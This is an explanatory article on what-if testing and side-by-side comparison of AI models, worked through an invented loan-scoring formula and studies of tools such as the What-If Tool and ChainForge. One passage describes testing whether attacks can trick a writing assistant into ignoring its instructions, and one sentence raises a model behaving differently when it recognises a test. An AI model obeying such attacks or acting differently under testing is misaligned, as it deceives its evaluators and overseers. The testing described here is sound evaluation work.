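# What-if testing and side-by-side comparison as ways to understand an AI model

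## What a what-if test asks of an AI system

In a what-if test, a person changes one or more of the details that an AI system works from, runs it again and compares the new result with the old one. People without technical training already do this. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) reports interviews with ten people who knew online credit-card and insurance services and needed no expertise in algorithms to take part. Eight described changing their details repeatedly, partly to get a favourable decision and partly to understand how the system reached it. A slightly different group of eight compared themselves with friends and wondered why the decisions differed. Because the interviewers accepted only people familiar with such services, the figures are evidence that the habit exists, but weak evidence of how common it is.

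Some companies have built products around what-if testing. FICO, whose credit scores most US lenders use, offered consumers a simulator that used the actual formula for one of its scores. According to FICO (2016), users could try up to 24 types of action, including forgetting a bill, refinancing a mortgage and maxing out a credit card.

### The parts of a test

A model is a program that turns inputs into an output. It is trained, which means that software set its internal numbers by fitting them to past examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. An input, often called a feature in technical writing, is one piece of information the model receives, such as an applicant's income or a word in a prompt. A profile is the full set of input values for one case. The output may be a score, a label or a text.

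These parts recur across very different systems. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) analyzed the what-if features described in 134 research papers on data analysis and user interfaces. In each, they found input variables, an output variable and a mechanism connecting them, whether a simple regression or a neural network. The same scheme fits language models, where the prompt takes the place of the profile. *Model Science* (2025) describes interfaces in which users edit the phrases of a prompt and watch the output change.

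An invented loan model, far simpler than anything a bank would use, makes the procedure concrete:

score = income (in £1,000) + 2 × savings (in £1,000) − 5 × missed payments

The lender approves any application that scores 30 or more. One applicant earns £30,000, has £2,000 in savings and has missed two payments. Her score is 30 + 4 − 10 = 24, so the lender refuses her. She can change one input at a time, leave the others as they were, and run the model again.

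| Change to the profile | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | Refused |
| Income rises to £36,000 | 30 | Approved |
| Savings rise to £5,000 | 30 | Approved |
| One missed payment instead of two | 29 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 34 | Approved |

With one missed payment instead of two, the score rises by five points but the decision stays the same. An applicant who could see only "approved" or "refused" would wrongly conclude that the second missed payment made no difference to the model.

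### Three questions a user may have

Somebody who changes an input and sees a different output may be after any of three things:

- how the model responds to the change;
- why the model gave the output it gave;
- what would happen in the world if somebody really made the change.

A what-if test shows how the model responds to one profile. When the applicant enters an income of £36,000 and the model returns 30, she knows the output for that profile without having to infer it. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, based their definition of intelligibility on this kind of knowledge. They called a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to an input will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Under an older criterion, the user had to be able to predict the output itself. Weld and Bansal pointed out that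 anyone who can do that can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse is not true. For example, the loan applicant might know that each missed payment lowers her score by five points without being able to work out her total.

How well one result applies to other profiles depends on the model. In the loan formula, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by five points, so a user who already knows the formula is a plain sum can learn this rule from a single test. A neural network can combine its inputs so that the same change matters a great deal for one applicant and not at all for another.

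It is harder to say why the model gave its output, because researchers disagree about what would count as an answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, borrowed an idea from the philosophy of knowledge that a fact explains a person's belief if the person would stop believing it were that fact false. By that standard, the low income explains the loan refusal because a higher income would have reversed it. Hoque and Mueller, however, think a tool that exposes only inputs and outputs helps with the "if" and leaves out the "why", since the user never sees the reasoning that leads from input to output.

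The table partly supports both positions. The refusal depends on the applicant's income, her savings and her missed payments. Changing any one of these can reverse it, so the tests give no basis for calling one of them *the* reason. An applicant who wants to dispute a wrongly recorded missed payment only needs to know that the refusal depends on it. An auditor who wants to know the lender's rule needs to know how the inputs combine, which a handful of tests may not reveal.

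A what-if test changes a number in a computer and leaves the applicant's circumstances as they were, so it doesn't show what would happen if those circumstances changed. Weld and Bansal retell a medical case in which researchers had trained a model to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and a history of asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. After checking the data, the researchers concluded that the likely cause was treatment, since patients with asthma typically receive prompt and aggressive care for lung problems. If a doctor changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's profile and ran the model again, the predicted risk would fall. That result would correctly describe the model's behaviour, but a hospital that took it to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia might withhold the care that had kept the death rate down. The model was highly accurate on its test data,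 so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The loan has the same gap. If the applicant borrows £3,000 from her brother and pays it into her savings account, the model will approve her, as the test indicated, but she will be no more able to repay the bank than before, and she will owe her brother as well. Her new score may also differ from the test result, depending on how she gets the money. The test was a held-fixed edit, which changes one input and keeps all the others the same. If she saves the £3,000 by skipping a bill, her missed payments rise to three, her score is 30 + 10 − 15 = 25, and the model refuses her again. A knock-on edit, which also updates the inputs that the change would affect in reality, would have shown this.

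Users easily mistake a change in a model's prediction for a change in the world. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) quotes an expert who would adjust the drugs and doses for a patient with hypertension "to see how these changes affect the patient's blood pressure", but such an interface shows only how the prediction changes. The paper also cautions designers that inputs move together. Heart rate, for example, often rises with blood pressure. Some providers of consumer tools caution users too. NerdWallet's *Use a Credit Score Simulator to Road-Test Financial Decisions* describes the results as "estimates — not predictions".

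### How it differs from related methods

In a what-if test, the person picks the change and the model supplies the output. In a counterfactual explanation, somebody specifies the output they would have preferred, and software usually searches for a change to the inputs that produces it. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant learns that the lender refused her because her income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have received the loan. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but changes to different inputs are hard to compare. For this hypothetical applicant, the software would need a way to determine whether £6,000 more income is a smaller change than £3,000 more savings or two fewer missed payments. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that several varied explanations would often be more helpful than a single "closest" one. Counterfactual explanations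 and what-if tests both describe only what the system "believes", which need not match reality. Wachter and colleagues said this explicitly of counterfactual explanations, and added that nobody needs to know any real causes to produce them.

European law has given counterfactual explanations some standing. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, and she asked how the assessment worked. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. The national court could, however, accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result. The company would choose which changes to describe, and the customer may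 have wanted to ask about others.

A list of important inputs is even more limited, because it is fixed before the user asks anything. For the loan model, such a list might rank missed payments first, because one missed payment changes the score more than one unit of any other input, or income first, because it contributes the most points to this applicant's total. Either ranking is defensible, but the user couldn't learn from it that removing one missed payment leaves the applicant one point short.

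Changing inputs and rerunning the model was the most common form of analysis in the systems that Gathani and colleagues examined, at 49%. About 19% dealt with the importance of inputs, and 17% worked backwards from a desired output, a group that includes counterfactual explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 85 articles on user studies of explanations, counted 44 that used interactive interfaces and 42 that used static ones. The survey counts any way of querying or adjusting an explanation as interactive, including chatbots, so the number of studies with true what-if tests must be smaller.

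Any what-if test produces a side-by-side comparison, which is a pair of outputs with a known difference in how they were produced. That difference can also be in the prompt or the model, as when a bank runs an old and a new version of its model on the same applicant. An A/B test instead assigns real users at random to two versions of a system and compares what happens to them.

Some informal experiments fall between these categories. In November 2025 women on LinkedIn began presenting themselves as men to see whether their posts would reach more people. One of them told Fortune (2025) that her impressions rose by 818% in the 24 hours after she changed her name, compared with the previous seven days. She had changed an input, but she could not show the same posts to the same readers a second time, and nobody had assigned users to groups at random. The Independent reported that another woman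 had rewritten her profile text as well as presenting herself as a man.

### Where the idea came from

The case for letting users put their own questions to a model owes much to an article by Weld and Bansal. They argued that a complete trace of a large neural network's calculation would be too complex for anyone to follow, but that any simplification leaves something out, and users can't tell whether the missing part mattered. People also need different things from an explanation. For example, a house-hunter whose mortgage application has failed has different concerns from a developer looking for a bug. Weld and Bansal concluded that no single explanation would do, and that users should be able to keep asking questions until they were satisfied.

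They listed seven kinds of follow-up, including asking why the model did not choose some other answer, asking for more detail, and editing the input to see how the prediction and its explanation change. They singled out editing the input as a direct test of a counterfactual and as a help to people contesting a decision, such as a driver whose record includes a conviction that a court has since overturned. In their example, a user suspects that an image classifier has recognised a fish by the background of the picture, so she removes the background and resubmits the picture. This was a sketch of what future systems might do, supported by psychological research on explanation as a kind of conversation, and they did not report how users of such a system had fared.

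Google released its What-If Tool in September 2018. Wexler (2018), in *The What-If Tool*, explained that probing a model had often meant writing custom code for each question, which made it hard for non-programmers to take part. The tool let users edit a case by hand and see the new prediction without writing code. Its makers at first hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users had to supply a trained model and a dataset, and Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in a paper also called *The What-If Tool*, acknowledged that the audience "ended up being more technical" than they had planned. They restricted the audience to people with some experience of machine learning, such as data scientists, product managers and computer science students.

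More recent work has returned to the people the decisions affect. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) proposes an interface in which users move a cursor along each input and see how their score changes, and it treats them as the experts on their own situation. Weld and Bansal had imagined such tests as a follow-up to an explanation, but here the tests largely replace the explanation, since users are expected to form their own sense of which inputs matter after enough attempts.

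## Changing inputs and running the model again

A user can give one input a new value, move it through its whole range, change several inputs together, or choose an output and have software search for a profile that produces it. The loan model is simple enough to try each of these by hand. Its score is income plus twice the savings, both in thousands of pounds, minus five points for each missed payment. The model approves applicants who score 30 or more.

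### One input, one new value

The applicant has an income of £30,000, £2,000 in savings and two missed payments, and is six points short of approval. Changing one input while holding the others fixed leaves the refusal in place if the change adds fewer than six points. Removing one missed payment added too few points to change the decision, although the model plainly uses that input.

A changed decision can also mislead. If she earned £35,900, her score would be 29.9, and a £100 pay rise would get her approved. Someone who saw only the decisions would find that £100 of income reversed one refusal and that a missed payment did not reverse another, even though the missed payment moves the score 50 times as far. An interface should therefore show the score next to the decision.

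The income she needs also depends on her other inputs. With £2,000 in savings, an applicant needs £26,000 if she has missed no payments, £31,000 if she has missed one and £36,000 if she has missed two. If our applicant told a friend with the same savings and no missed payments that he needed £36,000, she would overstate his requirement by £10,000. In this model the effect of a missed payment is the same for everyone, but the income threshold varies, so a threshold found for one applicant can't be assumed to hold for another.

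### One input over its whole range

Repeating the edit with many values of the same input gives an individual curve, which shows how one profile's score changes with that input. For our applicant, the income curve is a straight line, score = income − 6, which reaches 30 at £36,000. As missed payments go from zero to four, her score falls from 34 to 29, 24, 19 and 14.

Software draws such a curve by testing a limited number of values. Google's What-If Tool uses ten by default, spaced evenly between the lowest and highest values in the data. If applicants' incomes ranged from £12,000 to £75,000, the points would be £7,000 apart. Our applicant would score 27 at £33,000 and 34 at £40,000, and from the ten tests alone we could tell only that her threshold lies between those two incomes.

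A sweep can correct a conclusion drawn from a single edit. Wexler and colleagues demonstrated their tool on a neural network trained to predict from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. For one person with a capital gain of $3,411, the network gave a score of 0.336, below the cut-off of 0.5. When they raised the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991. Plotting the score across a range of gains showed that the network gave lower scores for a small gain than for either a large gain or none at all, so the single edit would have wrongly suggested that a larger gain always raises the score. A simpler linear model built for the same task showed a steady rise.

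The pattern was traced to the data, in which 90% of people had no capital gain and a few had gains of up to $100,000. Ten points spread over that range are about $11,000 apart, so they could miss a dip near $3,411, which lies between the first two. Users of the tool can set a narrower range, but they need a reason to suspect a dip there.

### Averages over many profiles

To describe the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, an analyst can draw the individual curve for every profile and take the average. The result is a partial dependence curve. (The What-If Tool uses that name for the individual curve as well, and calls the average "global".) For a model f and a dataset of n profiles, the height of the curve at the value v is:

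PD(v) = [f(v, rest₁) + f(v, rest₂) + … + f(v, restₙ)] ÷ n

Here rest₁ stands for all the other inputs of the first profile, rest₂ for those of the second, and so on. The software sets the chosen input to the same value v in every profile, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model on all the profiles and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for the next value.

The table applies this to income for our applicant and two others.

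| Applicant | Savings | Missed payments | Score at £30,000 | Score at £36,000 | Income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | £2,000 | 2 | 24 | 30 | £36,000 |
| Second | £5,000 | 0 | 40 | 46 | £20,000 |
| Third | £3,000 | 2 | 26 | 32 | £34,000 |
| Average | | | 30 | 36 | |

The average curve has the right slope, because each extra £1,000 adds one point for everybody. But it reaches 30 at an income of £30,000, which isn't the threshold for any of the three people, and the lender would refuse two of them at that income.

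Averages are more misleading when the same change helps some people and harms others. Suppose a second lender's model also counts credit cards. Each card adds four points for applicants with no missed payments, perhaps because they have shown they can handle credit, and subtracts four points for those who have missed some. Half the applicants are in each group.

| Credit cards | Score, no missed payments | Score, some missed payments | Average |
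|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 25 | 27 |
| 1 | 33 | 21 | 27 |
| 2 | 37 | 17 | 27 |

A single card gets an applicant with a clean record approved, but the average is flat, so an analyst who saw only the average would conclude that the model ignores credit cards. The effects in the two groups cancel exactly only because the groups are equal in size. If seven in ten applicants had a clean record, the average would rise by 1.6 points per card, which would still be wrong for both groups. Plotting the individual curves behind the average, or a separate average for each group, would show the difference.

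### Several inputs at once

Our applicant could also try changing two inputs together. If she removes one missed payment, she scores 29. If she instead adds £500 to her savings, she scores 25. The lender refuses her both times, so a user who tests one input at a time might dismiss both changes. If she makes both, she scores exactly 30 and the lender approves her.

The five points and the one point add up, and the decision changes because the total reaches the threshold. In an interaction, the effect of one input depends on the value of another, so changing both has a different effect from the sum of the separate changes. The second lender's model has an interaction. An applicant with some missed payments and no cards scores 25. Suppose that clearing her record would move her to the other column of the table. Adding one card alone lowers her score by four points and clearing her record alone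 raises it by four, so the separate effects sum to zero. Making both changes raises her score by eight, to 33.

Detecting this took four runs: the original profile, each change alone, and both together. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and if each input has five possible values, there are nearly ten million different profiles. A person working by hand can try only a few of them and must decide which are worth trying. A knock-on edit is also a joint edit, but its extra changes have to match what the first change would cause in reality.

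### Searching for the nearest different output

When software searches for a similar profile with a different output, it needs a rule for what counts as similar. The What-If Tool searches only profiles already in the dataset. For each numerical input, it divides the difference between two profiles by that input's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. It then adds the results over all inputs. Early users asked for an alternative, which squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root.

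Suppose the standard deviations are £10,000 for income, £4,000 for savings and one missed payment. Three past applicants got their loans:

| Approved applicant | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Score | Distance (sum) | Distance (squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £37,000 | £2,000 | 2 | 31 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | £34,000 | £4,000 | 2 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| C | £30,000 | £2,000 | 0 | 34 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

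A is the nearest to our applicant by the simple sum, so she would learn that she needs a higher income. B is the nearest by the squared version, because squaring counts one large difference more heavily than two moderate ones, and she would learn that a smaller rise in income and some savings would be enough. The result also depends on the other people in the data, since B would be the nearest by either rule if incomes had a standard deviation of £5,000. An applicant who sees only the result cannot tell that it depended on such choices.

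Using real profiles can overstate the change needed. Applicant A earns £37,000, although our applicant would need only £36,000. The advantage is that A's combination of inputs did occur, whereas software that makes up new profiles may produce combinations that nobody has. In the census example, the most similar person whom the network classified differently was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. The comparison alone can't show which of these three differences mattered, so the user would have to go back and edit them one by one.

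### Profiles unlike anything in the training data

A model returns an output for any values it can process, whether or not they make sense. The loan formula would approve somebody with an income of £2 million and 300 missed payments, at a score of 504. Less obvious cases come up whenever a user changes one input and holds the rest fixed. If a lender's model uses age and years in the current job, and a user varies years in the job from zero to 30 for a 25-year-old, the results will include a score for someone who started the job five years before birth.

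Two models can agree on real people and still disagree about an unrealistic profile, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the job. Suppose nobody in the training data began work before the age of 16. One model adds a point for every year in the job. Another does the same, but never counts more years than the applicant's age minus 16. Both models give every past applicant the same score, so testing accuracy on those applicants can't favour either model. For the 25-year-old, the first adds 30 points and the second adds nine. The data supports neither answer, and the curve on the screen doesn't show where the data ran out.

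Some profiles are possible but missing from the data. For example, a lender may never have had an application from a 25-year-old earning £400,000. Averaging doesn't avoid the problem, because a partial dependence curve gives everyone in the dataset the same value for an input, including people who could not have it. The average score for "30 years in the job", for instance, would include all the 25-year-olds.

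A dataset may contain plenty of 25-year-olds and plenty of people with 30 years in a job, but no 25-year-olds with 30 years in a job. Looking at the inputs one at a time would not reveal this gap, whereas a scatterplot of the two would show an empty corner. The What-If Tool can draw such plots. It can also arrange the data by distance from a chosen profile, which gives some idea of how many real cases are close to it. However, users have to think of checking, and a gap that involves three or more inputs may not show in any plot of two inputs.

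### The What-If Tool in practice

The What-If Tool displays a dataset as dots, one for each profile. The user selects a dot, changes its values in a side panel and runs the model again. The tool then shows the new score and how far it rose or fell. The side panel also shows the nearest profile with a different output, and a separate view plots how the score changes as a single value varies.

In one of three uses that Wexler and colleagues reported, a machine learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 cases from a model already in service and edited several by hand. The researcher then looked at the curves and found that, for one input expected to matter a great deal, the curve was flat for every case examined. This suggested that the model was not using the input at all, whereas a flat average could have come from opposite effects cancelling out. The researcher checked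 the code and found a bug that had for some time kept the input from reaching the model in service.

A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier one and noticed that the first version's predictions were almost always higher. The code that prepared that version's data had swapped the earlier and later measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

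The third case is harder to interpret. Students at MIT trained a model on records of stops by the Boston police, to predict whether an officer would search or frisk the person. As they expected, age, gender and race affected the predictions. But when they looked for similar records with the opposite prediction, they often found one that, apart from the date and time, differed only in the officer. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input.

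The tool's distance rule may have contributed to that result. When two profiles have the same value for a categorical input, the tool adds nothing to the distance between them. When the values differ, it adds the probability that two randomly chosen profiles would share a value. If 200 officers had each made the same number of stops, a different officer would add only 0.005 to the distance. If nine in ten of the people stopped were men, a different gender would add 0.82. The nearest case with the opposite prediction will therefore often have a different officer, even if changing the gender would also have reversed the prediction. The students also concentrated on cases with scores close to 0.5, where a small change can reverse the prediction. Their results are good evidence that the officer mattered to the model, but weaker evidence that the officer mattered most.

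The tool's makers chose all three cases, and no comparison group tried to find the same faults another way. The two bugs still show that editing inputs and comparing predictions can expose errors that ordinary accuracy measures miss, at least for people who can read the code afterwards.

As the design changed over 15 months of trials, the makers removed some interactivity from the part of the tool that deals with fairness. Users could move the threshold at which a score counts as a positive decision, and each move rearranged the dots on the screen. Designers usually regard such a direct link as good practice, but users found the constant changes and the accompanying delay confusing. The makers replaced the dots in that view with stable tables and charts of correct and incorrect predictions, which users much preferred. The complaints were about the threshold control, so they don't show that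 people find editing inputs confusing.

The What-If Tool is still available but receives little support. The release notes for TensorBoard, the Google software that included it, describe it as "unsupported" and record that its menu entry now leads to the Learning Interpretability Tool. That change dates from May 2023, according to the version history in Google's *TensorBoard lets you watch Tensors Flow*. DepScope's *witwidget*, a software index entry, lists October 2021 as the date of the last change to the separate version for programming notebooks. Some work on the code may be continuing, since SourcePulse's *what-if-tool by PAIR-code*, an automated project summary, lists a recent change.

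The replacement, LIT, comes from the same Google research initiative, PAIR, and began as a tool for language models. According to PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, it supports text, images and tables, lets users edit inputs by hand or with software, and can show two models or two examples side by side. Text has no numerical range to step through, so users try alternatives such as a different verb tense or pronoun. Version 1.3, released in October 2024 (SourceForge, 2024), let users examine prompts for large language models such as Gemini and Llama. A small team develops the tool as a research project.

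### What the kinds of edit have in common

Researchers have given these operations many names, including sensitivity analysis, forward mapping, goal-seeking and inverse modelling. Gathani and colleagues reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 and reduced the operations to a few common parts, which they call a grammar. In this grammar, every analysis has inputs, an output, a model, and at least one pair made up of a user action and a system response.

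In single edits, sweeps and joint edits, the user changes one or more inputs ("perturb" in the grammar) and the system runs the model again ("rerun"). These methods differ only in how many inputs the user changes and whether each gets one new value or a range. A partial dependence curve repeats these steps for every profile and averages the results. In a search, the user instead states the output they want, perhaps with limits on the inputs ("constrain"), and the system looks for input values that meet those conditions ("optimize"). One diabetes tool in the collection let users change only things they could act on, such as physical activity, and not their age or gender.

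Gathani and colleagues also found that the purpose of an analysis doesn't determine its form. Some researchers changed an input and reran the model to find the model's faults, while others did the same to judge the effects of a real intervention, such as how a 10% price cut would affect sales. A user can't tell from the on-screen controls which of these questions the result is fit to answer.

Gathani and colleagues suspect that simple input edits are the most common form because they are easier to build and evaluate than searches, though they did not test this. Their collection covers only research papers, so the balance may differ in commercial software.

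Most of the systems stopped after one action and one response, and none let users pass the result of a search directly into a new round of edits. Our applicant would need that second round. A search that can make up new profiles might show that an income of £36,000 is enough, but that leaves her no margin. Her score would be 29.9 if she earned £35,900, and 25 if she earned £36,000 but missed one more payment. To find that out, she would have to copy the suggested profile back into the model and change it herself.

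## Comparing two inputs, prompts or models side by side

A what-if test sets a profile against an edited copy of itself. People also compare cases they did not construct, such as their own application and a friend's, and they compare whole systems. The two outputs in a side-by-side comparison may come from:

- two inputs to the same model, such as two loan applications;
- two models that receive the same input, such as a lender's old and new formulas;
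- two prompts or settings for the same model, such as a request to a chatbot with and without the words "be concise".

If the two sides differ in only one respect, and the model always returns the same output for the same input, that difference must account for any gap between the outputs. Many comparisons people care about don't meet these conditions.

### Why did the lender approve my friend?

Our applicant, who scored 24, has a friend who earns £32,000, has £4,000 in savings and has also missed two payments. His score is 32 + 8 − 10 = 30, so the lender approved him. She could find out which difference mattered by changing her inputs to match his, one at a time.

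| Step | Income first | Savings first |
|---|---|---|
| Her own profile | 24, refused | 24, refused |
| After the first change | 26, refused | 28, refused |
| After the second change | 30, approved | 30, approved |
| Input that appears to flip the decision | Savings | Income |

If she changes her income to match her friend's first, savings appears to flip the decision, and if she changes her savings first, income does. All the outputs are correct. The friend's extra income is worth two points and his extra savings four, and she needs all six, so whichever change she makes second takes her over the threshold. She can't credit the approval to either difference alone, because it took both.

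The user can at least divide the points between the inputs, because this model is a plain sum and each input adds the same amount in either order. She can't do this when inputs interact. In the second lender's model, adding a credit card lowers the score of an applicant with missed payments by four points, but raises it by four if the user clears the missed payments first. The card's share of the gap therefore depends on when the user adds it.

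Comparing two people can still rule out some explanations. Our applicant and her friend have both missed two payments, so missed payments can't explain the gap between their scores, although they lowered each score by ten points. But she has to know everything about him that the model uses. If the model also counted how long he had been a customer and she didn't know that, she would attribute the whole gap to the inputs she could see. Real cases also tend to differ in many ways, and ten differences produce 1,024 possible mixtures of the two profiles.

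### When an A/B test is necessary

An A/B test assigns users at random because people who choose one version may differ from people who choose the other. If keen customers try a new app first, they may buy more than other customers whichever app they use. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a large enough difference in outcomes is evidence that the version caused it.

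When a question is only about the model, it is often simpler to run the same applicants through both versions than to randomly assign them to one or the other. Suppose the lender considers a new formula that subtracts four points for each missed payment instead of five. If our applicant went through the old formula and her friend through the new one, they would score 24 and 32. Only two of those eight points come from the formula, and the other six come from differences between the applicants. Random assignment would even out such differences over many applicants, but using the same applicants for both formulas removes them immediately. Our applicant scores 24 under the old formula and 26 under the new one. The lender doesn't need a second group of people because a computer can process her application twice.

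Researchers can compare two models' outputs by running both on the same inputs, but they need a randomized experiment to learn how people respond. A customer can't both receive a loan and not receive it, and seeing one version of a website can affect how a person responds to the other. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) used both methods to compare two face-recognition models that help people identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. To measure accuracy, the researchers ran both models on the same photos. The new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one 54%. To measure the effect on people, they gave 252 participants eight searches each and randomly chose which model supplied the results of each search.

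When the results included a correct match, participants found 63% of the matches with the new model and 56% with the old. About 81% of their identifications were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues consider this a minimal improvement. However, their measure counts only matches that the model showed the participant, so it leaves out the benefit of a model that retrieves more of them.

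Random assignment doesn't show which part of a version made the difference. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment that compares a new tool for teaching non-experts about language models with an older one, Transformer Explainer. Participants are randomly assigned one tool and take a knowledge test afterwards. The researchers can compare the two groups, but they can't measure how much any participant learned because nobody is tested beforehand. The tools also differ in much of their content, so a higher score would favour one tool as a whole without showing which feature helped.

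### When the same input gives different outputs

A language model may answer the same prompt differently on each run, whereas the loan formula gives our applicant 24 every time. The model produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

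*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) gives an example from an answer by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about an essay by Italo Calvino. The 26th token was "concerning", which had a probability of 11.8%, though "the" (15.1%), "through" (13.9%) and "in" (12.8%) were more likely. Another run could easily have produced one of those, and the rest of the sentence would have had to fit it.

Berry's tool displays two outputs side by side and can also rerun an unchanged prompt three to twenty times. Over five runs of the Calvino prompt, the word overlap between any two answers averaged 42%. Berry then made trivial edits to the prompt. Adding "step by step" gave an answer that overlapped 41% with the original, and adding a full stop gave one that overlapped 33%. Most of the difference in the last pair would probably have appeared without the edit, so someone who saw only that pair could overestimate the full stop's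 effect. Chance could also explain the remaining gap, because each edited prompt produced only one answer.

The size of the variation depends on what the user measures, because a model's wording can change a good deal while its verdict stays much the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. He submitted the same prompt twice in a row every day for 30 days. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the chatbot. They gave the same action opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the three Claude configurations and almost 4% for Gemini. A user who wants to compare verdicts should first measure how much the verdict varies between runs of the same prompt.

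Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev listed the actions in a new order each day, and he thinks this was the likely cause, because one more day of news could hardly affect the judgment of events months or years old. But the order and the date always changed together, so he could not fully separate their effects.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token. This reduces the variation between runs but does not reliably remove it. Vasilyev cites work by Atıl and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at that setting.

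### How many runs are enough

Suppose a lender has a language model read applications and recommend a decision. A tester submits one application 40 times as it stands, and 40 times with an added sentence about a career break. The model refuses the first version 12 times (30%) and the second 20 times (50%). The difference is 20 percentage points, but another 80 runs would probably give a different figure. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

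standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, here from about −1 to 41 points. If the tester repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes both zero and 40 points, so the sentence about the career break may have no effect or a large one, and it would be a mistake to report that it had none.

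With 160 runs of each version and the same refusal rates, the interval narrows to about 9 to 31 points, which excludes zero. Four times as many runs halve its width. The extra runs make the tester more certain about this one application, but the model might treat a career break differently in another. A claim about applicants in general would need many applications as well as many runs.

Testing many edits makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison with no real difference still has a 5% chance of producing one. Across 20 such independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a tester who tries 20 sentences and reports only the one that "worked" may well be reporting noise. The tester can apply a stricter level of 0.25% to each comparison, which brings the overall chance back to about 5% but makes real effects harder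 to detect. Alternatively, the tester can rerun the surprising comparison and judge it on the new outputs alone. Neither remedy helps if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, since every run could share the same distortion.

### Tools for comparing prompts and models

Running all these combinations by hand is tedious, and until recently the alternative was usually to write code. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *ChainForge*, describe an early visual tool for the job, which they released in 2023. Users write a prompt with blanks, list the values that can fill them, and choose the models. The software sends every combination and displays the responses side by side. The total is roughly:

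responses = prompts × models × responses per prompt

In one example, a developer wants to know whether users of a writing assistant could trick it into ignoring its instructions. Pairing each of three commands with each of four attacks gives 12 prompts. The tool collects three responses to each prompt from each of four models, 144 in total, and a short piece of code checks each response for signs that the attack succeeded. Three responses are enough to show that a model's answers vary, but an attack that works a third of the time would fail all three times in about 30% of cases.

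Arawjo and colleagues watched 21 people use the tool in a laboratory and interviewed eight others who had already used it, or its code, in their own work. They describe three modes of use:

- In *opportunistic exploration*, people send a few prompts, read the responses and revise their ideas.
- In *limited evaluation*, they have too many responses to read and set up a rough automatic score, such as whether the output has the right format.
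- In *iterative refinement*, they have a settled test and use it to check small changes.

About half the laboratory participants, especially those with little experience, never got beyond exploration. Expertise didn't guarantee progress. One participant, who claimed to be an expert in Python programming and had done research on image models, built an elaborate evaluation and then ran only one prompt through it. Researchers were there to help, so people working alone might find it harder.

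An education student from Indonesia asked several models what share of Indonesian students go to university, first in English and then in Indonesian. GPT-3.5 gave a different figure in each language. The difference was worth investigating, but GPT-3.5 might also have given two different figures if she had asked twice in English. She would have needed several responses in each language to tell whether the language affected the answer.

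In another task, all 21 participants saw the same stored responses from three models and chose the best model for making emails sound more professional. Eight chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. The comparison showed them how the models differed. They noticed similar features but valued them differently, depending on what they wanted from an email. One participant praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, and another rejected it because they were too long.

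The interviewees had more practical aims. Five were using ChainForge to work out how a language model could process data for them, and one of them concluded that the models were not reliable enough for the task. People who had given up on the tool were unlikely to volunteer for an interview, so this group probably makes it look more useful than it is to a typical newcomer.

Newer tools extend the same design. *LLARS* (2026) describes software in which subject experts and developers write prompts together, run every combination of prompts, models and data items, and see an estimate of the cost. But recent user studies of such tools have often recruited people who already know the technology. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports a study of whether a new way of prompting helps people inspect how changing a preference affects a text. All 12 participants used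 language models every day. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), all ten people who tried an interactive system for comparing models had experience developing or evaluating AI. These two studies therefore provide little evidence about how first-time users would manage.

### Comparing images to find harmful patterns

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, studied 45 students from subjects including design, public policy and computer science. The students spent 40 minutes looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from a written prompt. The interface could show the images from two prompts side by side.

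One participant looked at the images for "Pakistani people" and saw nothing wrong. After comparing them with the images for "Indian people", the participant noticed that the first set was much lower in quality and reported this as unfair to people from Pakistan. The participant couldn't have told from the first set alone what quality the program could achieve.

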